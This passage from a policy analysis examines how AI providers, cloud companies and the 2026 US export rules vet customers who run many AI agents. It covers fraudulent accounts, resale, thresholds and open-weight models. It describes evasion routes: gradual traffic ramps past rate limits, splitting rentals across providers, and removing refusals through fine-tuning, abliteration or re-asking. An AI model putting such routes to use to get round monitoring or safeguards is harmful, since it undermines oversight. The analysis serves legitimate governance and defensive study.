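The same accounts could have supported far more agents for a short time. At the current Start tier's limit of 100 agents each, 20,000 accounts could in theory run 2 million agents. The accounts would reach their monthly spending caps in 40 minutes, and Anthropic might not have enough spare chips to serve them. Their combined caps of $10 million a month, fifty times what one Scale account may spend, would pay for about 1,900 agents writing continuously at Opus 4.7 prices. Many new accounts start on lower limits, so the true figures would be smaller.

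All the counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and used the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's account as an allegation, and none of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. This similar complaint gives Anthropic's account some support, though OpenAI is also a competitor.

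If Anthropic's count of accounts is even roughly correct, thousands of fraudulent customers passed its sign-up checks, whether or not it named the right companies. They most often used accounts for education, security research and start-ups. Programmes that treat such groups generously give other people a reason to pose as members, and Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three types of account.

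### Resale and stolen logins

Resale weakens vetting even when the provider correctly links every account. Anthropic found that the reseller with 20,000 accounts also handled requests from unrelated customers. Linking the accounts would therefore identify only the reseller, which might not know or care what its customers were doing. Anthropic could close all the accounts at once, but to learn how large any one customer's deployment was, it would still have to separate that customer's agents from the others.

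Someone using a stolen login avoids the checks because the account's owner has already passed them, and also gets any special access the account has. Agents can find such logins themselves, as one did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI uses passkeys and lists of approved internet addresses to counter this risk, but it requires them mainly for its most sensitive models. On an ordinary account, the spending cap and the detection of a sudden change in behaviour may be the only safeguards against a thief, and the owner may notice the bill before either one works.

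The spies in the GTG-1002 campaign had their own accounts and needed few agents, so a better system for linking accounts might not have stopped them.

### Linking accounts and slowing them down

Providers can respond by making accounts harder to open, finding fraudulent ones sooner and giving new ones less capacity. A simple model shows how these measures combine. Suppose an actor opens a accounts per day, each survives for L days before the provider closes it, and each may run c agents. Once the numbers have settled, the actor has a × L accounts and can run

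N = a × L × c

agents at once. An actor who opens 100 accounts per day, keeps each for 30 days and runs 100 agents on each would have 3,000 accounts and 300,000 agents, leaving aside spending caps. If the provider closed accounts after three days and allowed new ones only ten agents, the same actor would have 300 accounts and 3,000 agents. Identity checks would reduce the figure further by lowering a. No single measure has to be perfect, because the improvements multiply.

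Anthropic compares behavior across accounts to find fraudulent ones sooner. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis is harmless, but it looks suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic also noticed accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Once it has linked a group of accounts, it can close them all at once, which disrupts the actor far more than closing them one at a time.

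Distillation is unusually easy to detect because it needs a huge number of similar requests. A group of agents attacking different organisations would produce more varied traffic. The agents might still share instructions, but so do many honest customers, since thousands of unrelated companies use the same popular scaffolding. A provider that linked accounts on similar text alone would close many honest accounts by mistake.

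Detection can also be too slow. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and considers this a success. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By the end, Anthropic had counted over 13 million exchanges. Finding a campaign after weeks may still help against a competitor that is slowly collecting training data, but it would be much too late against an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face.

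Providers can also warn each other. Anthropic says that it shares technical signs of these campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and that some of these organisations had seen the same actors on their own systems. It needs the cloud companies' help because the fraudulent accounts also reached Claude through their platforms, where Anthropic does not sign up customers itself. But a warning helps only if the provider receiving it can recognise the actor under another name.

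Limits on how quickly an account's traffic can grow give providers more time to vet customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both reject requests when traffic rises too sharply, even if the account is below its normal limit. An actor who plans months ahead can avoid these rejections by increasing traffic gradually, and an honest company that launches a popular product faces the same delay as an attacker.

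### How Ansari rates the checks

Ansari's survey covers six mechanisms for monitoring model use, seven for verifying claims about that use and seven for enforcing limits. He read the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in detail and that of AWS more briefly. He then rated each mechanism's readiness on a scale from "speculative" to "currently deployable", which means at least one major provider already sells the underlying technology. Account identity, access control and rate limits received the highest rating.

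Next he asked whom each mechanism could stop. He distinguished adversaries of low, medium and high capability in four roles, two of which matter most for customer vetting. A user sends requests to someone else's model, while a deployer runs the model and serves it. These are his ratings for five of the mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Low-capability user | Medium-capability user | High-capability user | Low-capability deployer | Medium-capability deployer | High-capability deployer |
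|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account identity and request tracing | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Access control | Adequate | Adequate | Partial | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Rate limits | Adequate | Partial | Partial | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
| Restrictions by place | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| Counting tokens | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Inadequate | Partial | Inadequate |

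The first and last rows fit the distillation campaigns well. A provider can count every token a capable user consumes without knowing who the user is. Of the twenty mechanisms, Ansari rates thirteen as adequate against a low-capability user, six against a medium-capability user and three against a highly capable user, such as an intelligence service.

Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable deployer, meaning a state or an organisation of similar strength, and rates seventeen inadequate. Nearly all of them depend on the company that runs the model to keep honest records and enforce its own rules. A state that runs a model on its own chips has no reason to do either, and a stricter identity check at OpenAI would not affect it.

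Ansari assigned these ratings himself, and a second rater reviewed only the readiness ratings of seven mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five, and the second was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. The ratings against adversaries had no second rater and are based on what providers document. Ansari didn't test whether anyone could get past the providers' checks.

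Some of Ansari's ratings are hard to defend. He rates token counting as inadequate against a low-capability deployer but partial against a medium-capability one, although the stronger deployer could presumably do anything the weaker one could. He also rates rate limits as partial against a state-level deployer because he argues that a state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a state with enough chips and an open-weight model would not need one.

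## How chip rental is vetted, and what the law requires

A customer that rents chips and runs an open-weight model does not go through the checks at OpenAI or Anthropic. Only the cloud provider can ask who the customer is, and it usually asks about payment. Researchers proposed much closer vetting in 2023. The US government has since required part of this vetting, but only for chips outside the United States and mainly to keep them from Chinese companies.

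### What a cloud provider can check

Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme would apply bank-style checks to very few customers. Providers would have to vet only those using enough computing power to develop a frontier model. The government would adjust this threshold as frontier models changed, so a university department or small company would rarely reach it.

Providers would apply the identity checks, record keeping and reporting described earlier to customers above the threshold, and could refuse or suspend those customers. Egan and Heim argue that this gives finer control than a ban on selling chips, because the government can limit how much computing power a customer gets and change the limit later. They also want other countries to adopt similar schemes, since customers could otherwise avoid vetting by renting abroad.

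In 2024 Heim and colleagues described how cloud providers could do much of this without reading customers' data. They proposed that providers protect AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. To verify a workload, a provider mainly needs to know how much computation it uses and whether it is training or inference.

The amount of computation follows from the bill:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation

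A provider can estimate a customer's total computation from the number of chips, the hours rented and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours because it charges for them, and it can measure utilisation or assume the highest plausible value. For example, a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at peak, so at 40 per cent utilisation the total is about 10^24 operations.

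To tell training from inference, the provider can look at the chips' power use and network traffic, without opening any files. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and they constantly exchange data because they are all adjusting the same model. Inference needs little traffic between racks, and its load usually rises and falls with demand.

### Why agents are harder to single out

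A threshold based on total computation, like Egan and Heim's, would miss most deployments of agents. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, or 64 billion per token for Kimi K2.6. If 1,000 agents each wrote 35 tokens per second and read 25,000 tokens of new input for every 1,000 they wrote, together they would perform about 6 × 10^16 operations per second and take more than fifty years to reach 10^26. A million such agents would take about three weeks, or longer if they reused cached input.

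A limit on how many chips a customer holds at once would suit agents better, but it would have to be low. A single Blackwell rack can run about 3,600 coding agents, and many ordinary companies rent that much hardware for chatbots or scientific work. Providers would then have to vet far more customers, and Egan and Heim's scheme would lose much of its appeal because it would no longer affect so few of them. A customer could also stay below the limit by renting one rack from each of ten providers.

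Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Most of the computation goes into the practice, which is inference, so a provider could mistake this kind of training for a deployment of agents.

Even if the provider correctly identifies a job as inference, it can't see the agents' instructions. Agents that break into networks would contact many outside computers, but so would agents that collect web data for a market research firm. The provider may not learn which kind it is hosting until a victim complains.

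### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers process medical records, trade secrets and unreleased products, and they need to trust that the provider won't look at them. Heim and colleagues address this concern by relying on billing records and hardware measurements, most of which providers already have. This works well for large training runs, where the amount of computation is itself the main concern, but less well for agents, because the same measurements can't be used to distinguish harmless agents from dangerous ones. A government that wanted to find the dangerous ones would be tempted to demand access to the customer's data.

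Identity checks create a privacy risk, because a provider that collects passports and the names of company owners has to protect them from thieves. The number of these records would stay small if checks applied only above a high threshold, but not if the threshold were low enough to cover a thousand agents.

The relative cost of vetting also depends on how much the customer rents. At Dean's estimate of $50,000 per chip, a Blackwell rack costs about $3.6 million, so a $10,000 check on a customer that wants a whole rack would add less than 0.3 per cent to that figure. The same check would make no sense for someone who rents one chip for an afternoon. Small cloud companies would find vetting harder than Amazon or Microsoft would, since those two already employ large compliance departments.

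American providers might also lose customers to foreign competitors with looser rules. Egan and Heim reply that other countries should adopt the same scheme, which could take years. A government can act sooner by attaching the vetting duty to the chips, since most data centre operators worldwide want American chips. The United States took this approach in 2026.

### American rules before November 2026

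In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule closer to Egan and Heim's scheme. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to identify every foreign customer and its beneficial owners. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposed identity check had no minimum rental size, so it would have covered a foreign customer who rented a single rack to run agents. The proposed reporting duty applied only to training. The proposal rested on President Trump's order of January 2021 and President Biden's order of October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

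Export controls developed separately. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the restriction to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Most lawyers thought Chinese companies could still rent the same chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there were renting them to Chinese customers.

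At first, BIS mainly worried about training. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to license chip exports to almost every country. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS also issued a policy statement warning suppliers to look out for cloud providers that trained models for Chinese companies, because the models might have military or weapons uses. The warning did not cover Chinese companies that rented chips to run agents with an existing model.

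In January 2026 BIS made customer vetting a condition of some chip sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible for companies to obtain licences for chips below the top of the range, such as Nvidia's H200. The rule requires the buyer to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese data centre that buys H200s must therefore screen its remote customers, for instance against US lists of restricted parties.

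That condition is hard to enforce, because BIS would have to find out how a company in China treats its own customers. It also leaves ordinary Chinese companies free to rent the chips. The same rule's limit on quantity may matter more. A seller can ship at most half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States.

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still covered subsidiaries wherever they were located, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But genuine data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using chips they already had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

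Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use of chips. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when BIS acted in November.

### The threshold in the November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, which means it binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. It took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

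Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. These countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as being from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The US Bureau of Industry and Security will decide each application on its merits.

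The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in a group.

BIS does not translate the threshold into hardware, but National Law Review estimates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five full GB200 racks would exceed it. These are the largest deployments that would stay below it, using the agent counts from earlier sections:

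| Hardware | TPP per chip | Most that stays below the threshold | Agents it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 chips | 1,060 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, with about 27,000 tokens of input |
| GB300 racks | 54,000 | 3 racks (216 chips) | 12,400 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, with about 27,000 tokens of input |
| GB200 racks | 36,000 | 4 racks (288 chips) | 14,400 on Kimi K2.6 with 25,000 tokens of input, or 1,200 with 128,000 |

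A restricted company can therefore rent enough chips for over ten thousand coding agents without reaching the threshold. This is a small amount of computing power by industry standards. Colossus 1, the data centre Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has about 400 times as much.

The threshold suits agents better than the one Egan and Heim proposed, because it limits computing power at any one time instead of a running total. The rule also covers both inference and training. But TPP, like H100-equivalents, leaves out memory, so three GB300 racks can run nearly twelve times as many agents as the H200s with almost the same aggregate TPP. If newer chips keep improving at inference faster than at arithmetic, the number of agents that can run below the threshold will keep growing.

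Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a seller could have supplied a customer with 26.9 million TPP per year without a licence. That is more than twice the new threshold, but the old limit applied to shipments to a customer, whereas the new one applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use.

### Whether the threshold applies to each customer

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents chips totalling 5 million TPP to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. No customer reaches the threshold alone, but if BIS counts them together, they have 15 million TPP and the centre needs a licence.

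Law firms disagree about whether the limit applies to each restricted company separately or to all of them combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as a limit on computing power for a single restricted company, and advises data centres to track how much they allocate to each "customer group". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS counts the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests adding their access together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule does not clearly settle the question.

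The rule's wording somewhat favours adding customers together, because it refers to companies in the plural and applies the threshold to the data centre. An operator that counts this way will be safe on either reading, though it may apply for licences it doesn't need. BIS could settle the matter when it responds to comments.

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as one. The links can be purely digital, so a cloud company can't stay below the threshold by giving a Chinese customer two racks in Singapore and three in Thailand if it runs the two sites as one system.

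The customer could still split its agents among unrelated cloud companies. Four racks from each of five companies would run about 72,000 agents with 25,000 tokens of input each, but each company would see only its own four racks. BIS might argue that the customer's software links the sites because it could spread work among them, but the companies would still have to discover the arrangement.

A 2023 BIS rule also covers some customers below the threshold. BIS now interprets it as requiring a licence for chips if a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, meaning it uses more than half of the centre's computing power. A Chinese company renting two racks, with 5 million TPP, could therefore need a licence if those were the only racks in the data centre, but could rent the same two racks in a large data centre without one.

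### Customers' customers

The November rule also covers foreign intermediaries that a Chinese company might use to hide its involvement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble, which extends the rule to a customer outside the restricted countries that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides that company with models. The rule calls these "SI models" because its term for AI is "Super Intelligence".

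"Providing" a model appears to include selling the use of it, in which case the rule covers hosted models as well as chip rental. For example, a company from an allied country could put a data centre in Brazil over the threshold by renting ten racks there, running an open-weight model on them and selling tokens to Chinese firms.

It is unclear how a data centre should measure this. Agents from hundreds of customers may share one rack. If a Chinese company's agents produce a tenth of a rack's tokens, the company might count as having access to a tenth of the rack's TPP or to all of it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that companies will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across their customers.

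The seller of the chips must also collect information about how the data centre vets its customers, including whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows the chips are for a prohibited use, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking questions. It has to resolve the doubt before it ships anything.

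This duty could lead to more vetting than the threshold alone would suggest. To show that no restricted company uses more than 12 million TPP, a data centre has to know who owns its customers, including many who rent much less. But the checks concern nationality and ownership, so a data centre can satisfy them without asking what a Brazilian or French customer's agents will do.

If a data centre starts to serve a restricted company above the threshold after its chips are delivered, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips, even though they have not moved or changed owner. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can therefore cover chips already installed. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this.

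Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that applying by then isn't enough. BIS has not defined "significant volume", but WilmerHale think it probably means the 12 million TPP threshold.

Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social networks, are exempt. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, so a language model agent would not qualify.

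### Five countries and the American exemption

The November rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers these countries likely places for chips to be diverted to prohibited users. Holland & Knight say shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless the transaction involves only approved companies.

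A company with headquarters in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without this licence, as long as the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. This exemption gives American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft an advantage over local ones. A Malaysian company must wait for a licence to import the same chips for a data centre.

American companies get no such exemption from the limit on remote access. An American company's data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to serve a Chinese company above the threshold.

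### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports of goods, software and technology, and their transfer within foreign countries. Renting a chip over the internet isn't obviously an export or a transfer, because the chip stays where it is while the customer sends data and gets results back.

BIS itself used to take this view. WilmerHale quotes earlier guidance in which BIS told companies that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. So the November rule makes it look as if BIS has changed its mind about what the 2018 act allows.

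In BIS's defence, it has long restricted exports based on what the buyer will do with them. Requiring a licence for new chips bound for a data centre with Chinese customers follows that pattern, and the data centre can avoid the requirement by refusing those customers. BIS may also have supported the new law only to remove doubt about its authority.

The rule has a weaker legal basis where a data centre already owns its chips and imports no more, because BIS has to argue that serving a new customer counts as a new transfer of a lawfully imported chip. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not clearly identify which prohibition existing data centres would break by continuing without a licence after the 90 days.

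BIS's claim that the 2023 rule has always covered chips used mainly by a remote Chinese customer is also contentious. BIS encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review treats BIS's reading as a retroactive ban, because many companies had built data centres believing that such rentals were legal.

A court may not settle these questions soon, because the 2018 act exempts most of BIS's decisions from the usual kinds of judicial review. Many data centre operators will probably comply anyway, because those that refuse could lose access to the next generation of American chips, which may be worth more to them than one large Chinese customer.

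BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. A later administration could change the rule without going to Congress.

### Who can still rent without vetting

The new controls leave many ways to rent enough chips for a large deployment:

| Customer | What the US export rules require |
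|---|---|
| American company renting in the United States | Nothing |
| Chinese company renting in the United States | Nothing under the November rule |
| Chinese company renting abroad, above 12 million TPP | A licence |
| Chinese company renting abroad, below 12 million TPP and using less than half of the data centre | No licence, but the data centre should know who owns it |
| French company renting abroad for its own work | No licence, though the data centre may check who owns it |

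BIS regulates exports, and chips in American data centres haven't been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the November rule doesn't apply to data centres in the United States. A Chinese company may therefore face stricter rules when it rents American chips in Kuala Lumpur than in Virginia. The January 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of American cloud companies, but no rule has replaced it. US sanctions still forbid dealings with particular people and companies, which gives providers some reason to check customers' names.

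For the other customers, the legal requirements don't depend on how much they rent. An American company could rent a thousand racks, enough to run 3.6 million agents with 25,000 tokens of input each, and no US export rule would require anyone to ask how it planned to use them. The cloud provider might ask before signing such a large contract, but the law leaves that choice to the provider. A criminal group using a legitimate-looking company in France or the United States would also pass an ownership check designed to find links to China.

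Other governments have not filled these gaps. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that develop, supply or use AI systems, but it does not require cloud providers to vet customers who rent chips for inference. The United Kingdom has no general AI law that would require this. Chinese law comes closer by requiring many online services to verify their users' real identities. This helps the authorities trace an account to a person, but it doesn't limit how many agents that person may run or require anyone to check what the agents are for.

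### Smuggled chips

Vetting also does nothing about chips smuggled past export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales, so researchers have to infer the total from court cases, traders' accounts and market data.

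The median estimate of 140,000 chips is about 185 times the 758 H100s that would exceed the November threshold. If all 140,000 performed like the H200s in the Artificial Analysis test, they could run about 196,000 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. But many of the chips were probably older or less suitable for inference, and their owners may have used them for training. Even a tenth as many agents, about 19,600, would be a very large deployment with no cloud provider to vet it.

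The 2026 rules could either reduce or increase smuggling. Chinese companies that can buy H200s legally have less reason to pay smugglers for them, but those that lose rented capacity abroad may look for smuggled chips at home. The licence requirement for the five added countries should make smuggling through them harder, although smugglers can move to a country without one.

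## What open-weight models let anyone run

An actor that has chips needs little else to run an open-weight model, which it can download from a site such as Hugging Face. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on rented H200, B200 and B300 chips. CAISI sent no requests to Z.ai, so the company had no account to check, no traffic to limit and no prompts to read.

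Only hardware limits how many agents someone can run on an open-weight model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't take the model back, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that the developer also can't ban a user or repair a weak safeguard.

Licences add few restrictions. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026 under a licence that requires a separate agreement from companies that sell the model as a service and take in more than $20 million a year, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The earlier Kimi K3 has similar conditions, but they don't apply to internal use, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains. A company could therefore run a million K3 agents for its own purposes without asking Moonshot, and a criminal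 would ignore the licence.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Filters and account bans work only while the provider runs the model. An open-weight developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo that training. One method is to fine-tune the model, training it further on examples in which it complies. Another is abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity behind refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Controls on an outside platform can survive fine-tuning that removes those inside the model, as Ansari notes, but a person using their own chips has no such platform.

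An attacker may not need either method. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about computer security. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop a working attack from a known flaw without stating a malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's security tasks, and AISI got around this by asking again.

Moonshot tried a measure that is harder to reverse. Metro Libre reports that the company left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training. The released model solved 81 per cent of the problems in a hard security test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the restriction. To recover the difference, a user would have to teach the model new skills instead of restoring access to skills it already had. But the difference is small, and the figures are Moonshot's own.

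### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open-weight and closed models is usually measured as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months.

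Government testers found somewhat longer lags. In CAISI's overall assessment, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI had earlier placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to Signal and Syntax's *AI Research Verified*. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on security tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

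Two later measurements cover newer models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from Artificial Analysis and measures the gap between open and closed models in days.

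| Measure | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Edwards and Emberson | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Overall tests, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Short security tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short security tasks, AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber index, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
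| General index, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| General index, Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

Amazon Ergo was the best American open model when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 because 29 days had passed without a better open model. A lag therefore depends on when someone measures it. It is also counted from the closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

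Moonshot presents K3.1 Pro as nearly equal to frontier models on agent tasks. In its own tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has agents complete command-line tasks, the model scored 65.7 per cent, against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists a context window of up to a million tokens. Moonshot also offers Agent Swarm, a feature in which one agent divides a job among many others. Anyone who runs the weights can build similar scaffolding, so running many agents doesn't require Moonshot's product.

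The French company Mistral released the weights of a competing model, Mistral Large 4, in the same week as K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues had already judged in August, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic most of its money. The closed-model companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released new flagship models, all within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

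### What a lag of months means for long tasks

Four months sounds short, but the length of task that AI models can complete grows exponentially. METR measures it as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every d months, a model that is m months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of

2^(m / d)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models, whose horizon doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the best closed model's horizon is 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long as the best open model's, so when the closed model's is 12 hours, the open model's is about 7. If the lag were seven months and the doubling time four, the ratio would be 3.4.

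Mozilla also estimates that the open models' horizon doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and the company, which makes the Firefox browser, has long campaigned for open software.

The lag between open-weight and closed models can hide a large gap in capability, as a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven.

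A small difference in the success rate at each step can produce such a gap. If every step were equally hard, a model that completes the whole attack one time in ten would succeed at 93 per cent of the steps it tries, and one that completes it seven times in ten would succeed at 99 per cent. Real steps vary in difficulty, but errors add up in the same way on any long task.

A test made up of short questions would barely show the difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 95.5 per cent. But on an unpublished CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a whole program in another language, GLM-5.2's programs passed 42 per cent of the checks and GPT-5.5's passed 78 per cent.

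Developers may also have trained on published tests or tuned their models to them. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some companies that host open models for private testers serve degraded versions, which may explain part of the difference. Degraded hosting can't explain CAISI's six-month figure for GLM-5.2, because CAISI hosted the model itself.

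Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, attributes the larger gap on long attacks to open models coping less well with situations unlike those in their training. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with these models. AISI is more cautious about the cause. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

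An actor with many agents can make up part of the gap through repeated attempts. If K3 has a one-in-ten chance of completing the attack and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give it a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Running more agents helps much less with the most serious attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, which let an attacker run any code. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 achieved this on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20.

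Agents can also improve their results by thinking for longer. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-V3.2, which outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The extra tokens take up hardware, so if each task needed 2.5 times as many, a rack that could otherwise run 3,600 agents would do only as much work as 1,440.

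### The smallest machine for a trillion parameters

The weights have to fit in the chips' fast memory:

memory for weights = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. Each chip in a GB200 rack has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so three could hold the model and leave about 58 gigabytes for caches, enough for about 66 agents with 25,000 tokens of context each. Eight older H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes each, could also hold the model.

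Cloud companies usually rent chips in machines of eight, at prices that vary with the chip and the contract. Dean's estimate of $50,000 to own a B200 comes to about $1.40 an hour over four years of constant use. A cloud company must also cover idle hours and make a profit, so $3 to $5 an hour per chip is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, a machine of eight B200s would cost roughly $600 to $1,000 a day.

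That is a small sum for such a capable model. The same money would pay for one or two agents on GPT-6 Astra at the prices and usage assumed earlier.

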